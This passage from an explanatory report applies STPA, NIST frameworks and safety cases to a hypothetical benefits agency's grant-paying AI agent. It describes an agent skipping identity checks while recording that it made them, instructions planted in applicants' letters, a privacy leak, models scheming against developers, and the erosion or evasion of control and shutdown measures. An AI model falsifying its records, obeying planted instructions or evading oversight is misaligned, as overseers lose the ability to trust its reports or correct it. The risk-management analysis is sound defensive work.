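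The tool was tested on five devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. All the technologies it named appeared in the devices' documents, but only 63.2% of the vulnerabilities it retrieved were correct matches. A language model scored the attack scenarios at 95.3% for accuracy, and the slowest took just over three minutes. These percentages measure how much of the output was right, but not how many attacks the tool missed, which matters more for a hospital or a benefits agency.

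Joint analysis can also produce rules that a computer enforces. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that reschedules meetings. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to the user's colleagues. No attacker is involved, though one could cause the same leak by planting an instruction.

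Doshi and colleagues use the rule that an agent's email must not contain information private to anyone but its recipient, whatever led the agent to include it. Separate software checks each action before the agent can take it. It blocks some actions, requires others, lets harmless ones through, and asks the user about the rest. The researchers built a small mathematical model of this setup and had a program search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program soon found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people while following the rules.

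That guarantee depends on correct labels. If an appointment isn't labeled private, the rule won't protect it. The researchers had not yet built the checking software for real agents, and they think the approach suits agents with one narrow job much better than general-purpose ones. The grant agent has such a job, and the agency could set a rule that no text in an applicant's letter can change a bank account.

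Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied ordinary STPA to three different systems: a statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a learning system that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the method's main steps work for AI but need adapting, because AI models can be opaque and their outputs complex. STPA also helped them trace each harm to the people who could reduce it, as the agency must do to draw up its list of owners.

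None of these studies measured whether organisations that use joint analysis have fewer accidents or successful attacks. They are reasonable evidence that the method finds problems, which is currently the main reason to use it.

### Two NIST frameworks and one argument

NIST publishes separate guidance on AI risks in general and on cybersecurity for AI. The four functions in its AI Risk Management Framework are govern, map, measure and manage (*AI RMF Core*, 2023). An agency using the framework can assign owners under "govern", list harms and the paths to them under "map", collect evidence under "measure", and choose responses under "manage". NIST doesn't intend the functions as a checklist or a fixed sequence, and it is revising the framework.

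NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* gives more detail on the hostile path. The preliminary draft, published in December 2025 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The agency needs the first to protect its agent from planted instructions, and the third because fraudsters may use AI to forge payslips.

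Megas and colleagues limit the draft profile to cybersecurity. An agency that used only the profile could therefore protect its agent well but never measure how often the agent refuses eligible people. The Risk Management Framework also covers safety, so it is the better starting point, with the profile as a supplement. NIST is also writing lists of specific security controls for AI, including for single agents and groups of agents.

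NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, renamed to match the US government's term "super intelligence", is not final. NIST was still reviewing comments after three working sessions in April and May 2026.

A safety case combines the results of the analysis in one argument. Mylius describes it as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, in which the developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones and supports them with evidence. For the grant agent, the main claim might be that it can issue payments without staff approval at an acceptable level of harm. The agency would then need a different kind of evidence for each of three smaller claims: that accidents are rare enough, that attacks are hard enough, and that the agent will not act against its developer's intent or cannot do much damage if it does.

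STPA identifies the hazards that the argument has to address. Mylius argues that without a systematic search for hazards, nobody can be very confident that the argument covers every important risk. A safety case can also look more complete than it is. Mylius cites a view that AI companies are unlikely to produce cases that give high assurance, because it is hard to achieve adequate security and to rule out that a model is scheming against its developer. The agency can still learn from an incomplete case, provided it records the gap and gives the agent less authority because of it.

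### The heating grant, path by path

The figures in this example are invented. The agency receives 200,000 applications a year, and the agent decides 2% of them wrongly. Each of these 4,000 mistakes costs about £500, either in money paid to the wrong person or in hardship and appeals.

The agency estimates a 25% chance that somebody will find a working trick during the year and take £8 million before staff notice. It puts the chance that the agent will start skipping checks to meet a processing target at 5%, which would also cost £8 million. The table covers one harm, a grant that goes to the wrong person or fails to reach the right one.

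| | Accident | Hostile person | Model acting against its developer's intent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **How it happens** | The agent misreads a scanned payslip. | A gang hides instructions in supporting letters or forges changes of bank details. | The agent skips identity checks and records that it made them. |
| **Expected loss a year** | 4,000 × £500 = £2 million | 25% × £8 million = £2 million | 5% × £8 million = £0.4 million |
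| **Evidence** | Staff recheck a random sample of real decisions, refusals included. | Red-teamers attack the agent and adapt to its defences, with their time and budget stated. | Testers compare the agent's records with what it actually did, in tests it cannot easily recognise. |
| **Possible measures** | Staff review of uncertain decisions | Strict fraud screen | Logs that the agent cannot edit, with an independent audit |
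| **Owner** | Head of grants | Head of security | Head of digital services, who can suspend the agent |
| **Reporting route** | Appeals team, then the supplier | Police and the national cyber security agency, then the supplier | The supplier, then any AI regulator with a duty to investigate |

Staff who notice something odd should report it to a single address, because they often won't know which column it belongs in. All three owners can then see the report, and any of them can act before the cause is clear.

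A test of the hostile path can also reveal ordinary mistakes and false records, so one test can provide evidence for more than one column. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes tests in which the user gives an agent a requirement and somebody else contradicts it in a record the agent has to read, for example by redirecting a payment. The testers check whether the agent obeys the wrong person. On every run, they also check whether it did something irreversible outside its task or reported success on work it had not finished.

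The agency has £500,000 to spend and three options, each of which would use the whole budget:

- Staff review catches 60% of the agent's mistakes and 5% of the fraud.
- A strict fraud screen stops 65% of the fraud, but wrongly blocks 800 eligible applicants, at £500 each.
- Payment limits with an independent audit cut losses from mistakes and from fraud by 40% each, and losses from the agent's own misconduct by 75%. Software outside the agent enforces the limits and holds any payment to a recently changed account until staff have checked it.

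| Option | Accidents | Hostile people | Model's misconduct | Total saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff review | £1.2 million | £0.1 million | £0 | £1.3 million |
| Strict fraud screen | −£0.4 million | £1.3 million | £0 | £0.9 million |
| Payment limits and audit | £0.8 million | £0.8 million | £0.3 million | £1.9 million |

The agency would choose staff review if it considered only accidents, and the fraud screen if it considered only attacks. The attack-only calculation would leave out the 800 families the screen wrongly blocked. Payment limits and the audit rank second against both accidents and attacks, but save the most overall. Compared with that choice, ignoring attacks would cost the agency £0.6 million a year, and ignoring accidents would cost it £1 million.

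The estimate of a 25% chance of attack is little more than a guess, so the agency should find out how wrong it could be before the choice changed. Let H be the expected yearly loss from attacks, in millions of pounds. The three options then save:

Staff review: 1.2 + 0.05H

Strict fraud screen: 0.65H − 0.4

Payment limits and audit: 1.1 + 0.4H

Payment limits and the audit remain the best choice as long as H is between about 0.3 and 6. If a successful attack costs £8 million, that range covers any probability from about 4% to 75%, so the agency doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 10% or 40%. But staff review would become the best option if the agent made mistakes in more than 5% of cases. The agency can measure this accident rate by sampling, and should do so before it spends the money.

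The largest possible loss matters as well as the expected loss. The fraud screen makes a theft less likely, but one that gets through could still cost £8 million. If the payment limits work by stopping thefts earlier, they reduce the largest possible loss to £4.8 million. An agency that could not absorb an £8 million loss would have a further reason to choose the limits.

The paths may also be connected. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025), a study of automated vehicles, treats the risks of accidents and attacks as dependent on each other. At the agency, staff could be so busy correcting mistakes that they overlooked a fraud. Adding up expected losses is still correct when risks are connected, but a year in which everything goes wrong is more likely than if they were independent.

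The table leaves out the delays that payment limits cause. A family that has just changed banks will wait longer for its money, possibly in January. The head of grants should require a deadline for each check, after which a member of staff must decide.

### One team or two?

An organisation can make one combined team responsible for all the measures in the table, or divide them between a safety team and a security team that meet to review each one. There is little direct evidence on which works better for AI.

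A combined safety and security team has one budget and one list of incidents, so a strange entry in an agent's log is less likely to be missed because each office left it to the other. Before the Hugging Face break-in, the OpenAI leaders who dealt with an outage did not know what the agents' messages meant. People who understood both the infrastructure and the models might have recognised the messages as a warning.

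However, safety and security call for different skills. Qi and colleagues write that safety work often requires understanding the society a system operates in, while security work requires people who can think like an attacker and defend against one who adapts. A combined team with nine security engineers and one benefits specialist would probably be good at spotting forged letters but poor at noticing that disabled applicants were giving up.

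Separate teams can also catch each other's omissions, as the attackers did in the drone wargame. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes another danger of centralising. It applies three system-safety methods, including STPA, to an imaginary AI company whose staff use a coding agent. One group at the company sets the rules for the programmers, the agent, the code reviewers and the monitoring system. If that group becomes more lenient, all four controls weaken together. A combined safety and security team could create the same weakness.

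A small agency probably cannot staff separate safety and security teams, but it can have one team for both and pay outside red-teamers to challenge it. A large agency or an AI developer can keep two teams, as long as they share a list of harms and a reporting address, and one named person settles their disagreements.

The safety and security teams should each write down what they expect a measure to do before they read the other's assessment. Carlucci and colleagues warn that someone who reads an AI agent's explanation along with its code may only confirm the explanation, even without time pressure. They inferred this from how the review process works and did not measure it. A safety team that reads the security team's reasons first could likewise only confirm them.

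Whichever structure an organisation chooses, somebody must have the authority to stop the system. Carlucci and colleagues compared leading AI companies' published safety frameworks with other public documents and found four tasks with no named person or team responsible: maintaining access rules, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. The documents named somebody who could temporarily extend a model's use before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it. The companies may have assigned these tasks internally without saying so publicly. The agency can avoid this doubt by naming the person who may suspend the grant agent, and a deputy for weekends.

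Timing matters as much as authority. In the same study, the company's overseers could order the agent to stop but still be too late, because a warning was waiting in a queue or the decision needed several approvals. The agency should therefore rehearse a suspension and time it. If the agent can issue 100 payments a minute and suspending it takes half an hour, 3,000 payments worth £1.5 million will go out after somebody has noticed the problem.

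### Harms without a fault or an attacker

Critics object that dividing AI risks into accidents and attacks leaves out structural harms, which nobody in particular causes. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued this in a 2019 essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI*. For example, AI that is good at analysing sensor data could make a country fear that a rival will be able to find and destroy its nuclear missiles. That fear could make war more likely even if the AI works correctly and nobody misuses it.

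A related objection concerns social harms. Raji and Dobbe, whom Qi and colleagues cite, want AI safety to cover the people and institutions around a system as well as its technical behaviour. Qi and colleagues accept that their two categories don't explicitly cover research on fairness and privacy, and that risk management should draw on that research.

Published classifications partly support the critics. The International AI Safety Report includes systemic risks as a third group, alongside malicious use and malfunctions. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks identified in other publications, sorts them by intent. In its first edition, from 2024, a little over a third of the risks were unintentional, about a third were intentional, and more than a quarter fitted neither label or were described without specifying intent. The database has grown considerably since, so these shares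 may have changed. They also reflect what people have written about, not how often each kind of harm occurs.

The agency can easily add social harms to its table, because STPA lets analysts count the loss of anything stakeholders value. *E-LENS* (2025) gives fairness and reputation as examples. The agency can add a row for grants that reach some groups less often than others, and ask the same three questions about it. The disparity may come from an accidental bias in the training data, or from a fraudster who uses elderly people's names until the agent becomes less likely to approve grants for elderly people.

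Structural harms, which arise while everyone does their job and no one attacks, need a new column. Carlucci and colleagues describe how this could happen inside a single organisation. Staff grant exceptions one at a time. Somebody removes warnings that have never caught anything. The agent produces more work every month, but the number of reviewers stays the same. Each decision makes sense by itself, but after a year, problems that one control used to catch get past all of them. A new version of the model can open a similar gap overnight if the monitoring was set up for the old one.

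Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they show that such a decline could happen, not that it has. Their method for finding it also assumes that nobody, including the AI, is trying to defeat the controls. An organisation therefore has to look separately for gradual decline and deliberate evasion.

For the heating grant, the new column might contain three entries.

| Harm | How it arises without a fault or an attacker | Evidence | Measure | Owner |
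| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controls weaken over time | Exceptions accumulate and the workload outgrows the staff | Number and age of exceptions; time from warning to response; cases per reviewer | Exceptions expire after 90 days; a new review whenever the supplier changes the model | Head of the agency |
| Eligible people stop applying | Every request for documents follows the rules, but some people cannot meet them all | Applications from each group, compared with the number who qualify | A telephone service with staff who can accept other proof | Head of grants |
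| Many public services fail at once | Each agency separately chooses the same popular model | A government-wide list of which services depend on which model | A second supplier for essential payments; paper procedures that staff practise | A central ministry |

Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies publish only totals for open exceptions and give the details to an auditor in confidence, because a published list would help an attacker.

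The people who stop applying will not appear in the agent's error rate, because the agent never receives applications from them. The agency would have to look for them with a survey or through charities that know them. Safety and security engineers are unlikely to think of this, which is a good reason to include someone in the review who represents applicants.

The agency cannot prevent the shared failure in the last row by itself. It can keep its paper procedures ready and switch to a less common model, but if every other agency stays with the popular model and that model fails, most public services will still stop on the same day. Somebody with authority over all the agencies has to be responsible for that risk, and the agency's part is to tell the ministry which model it depends on.
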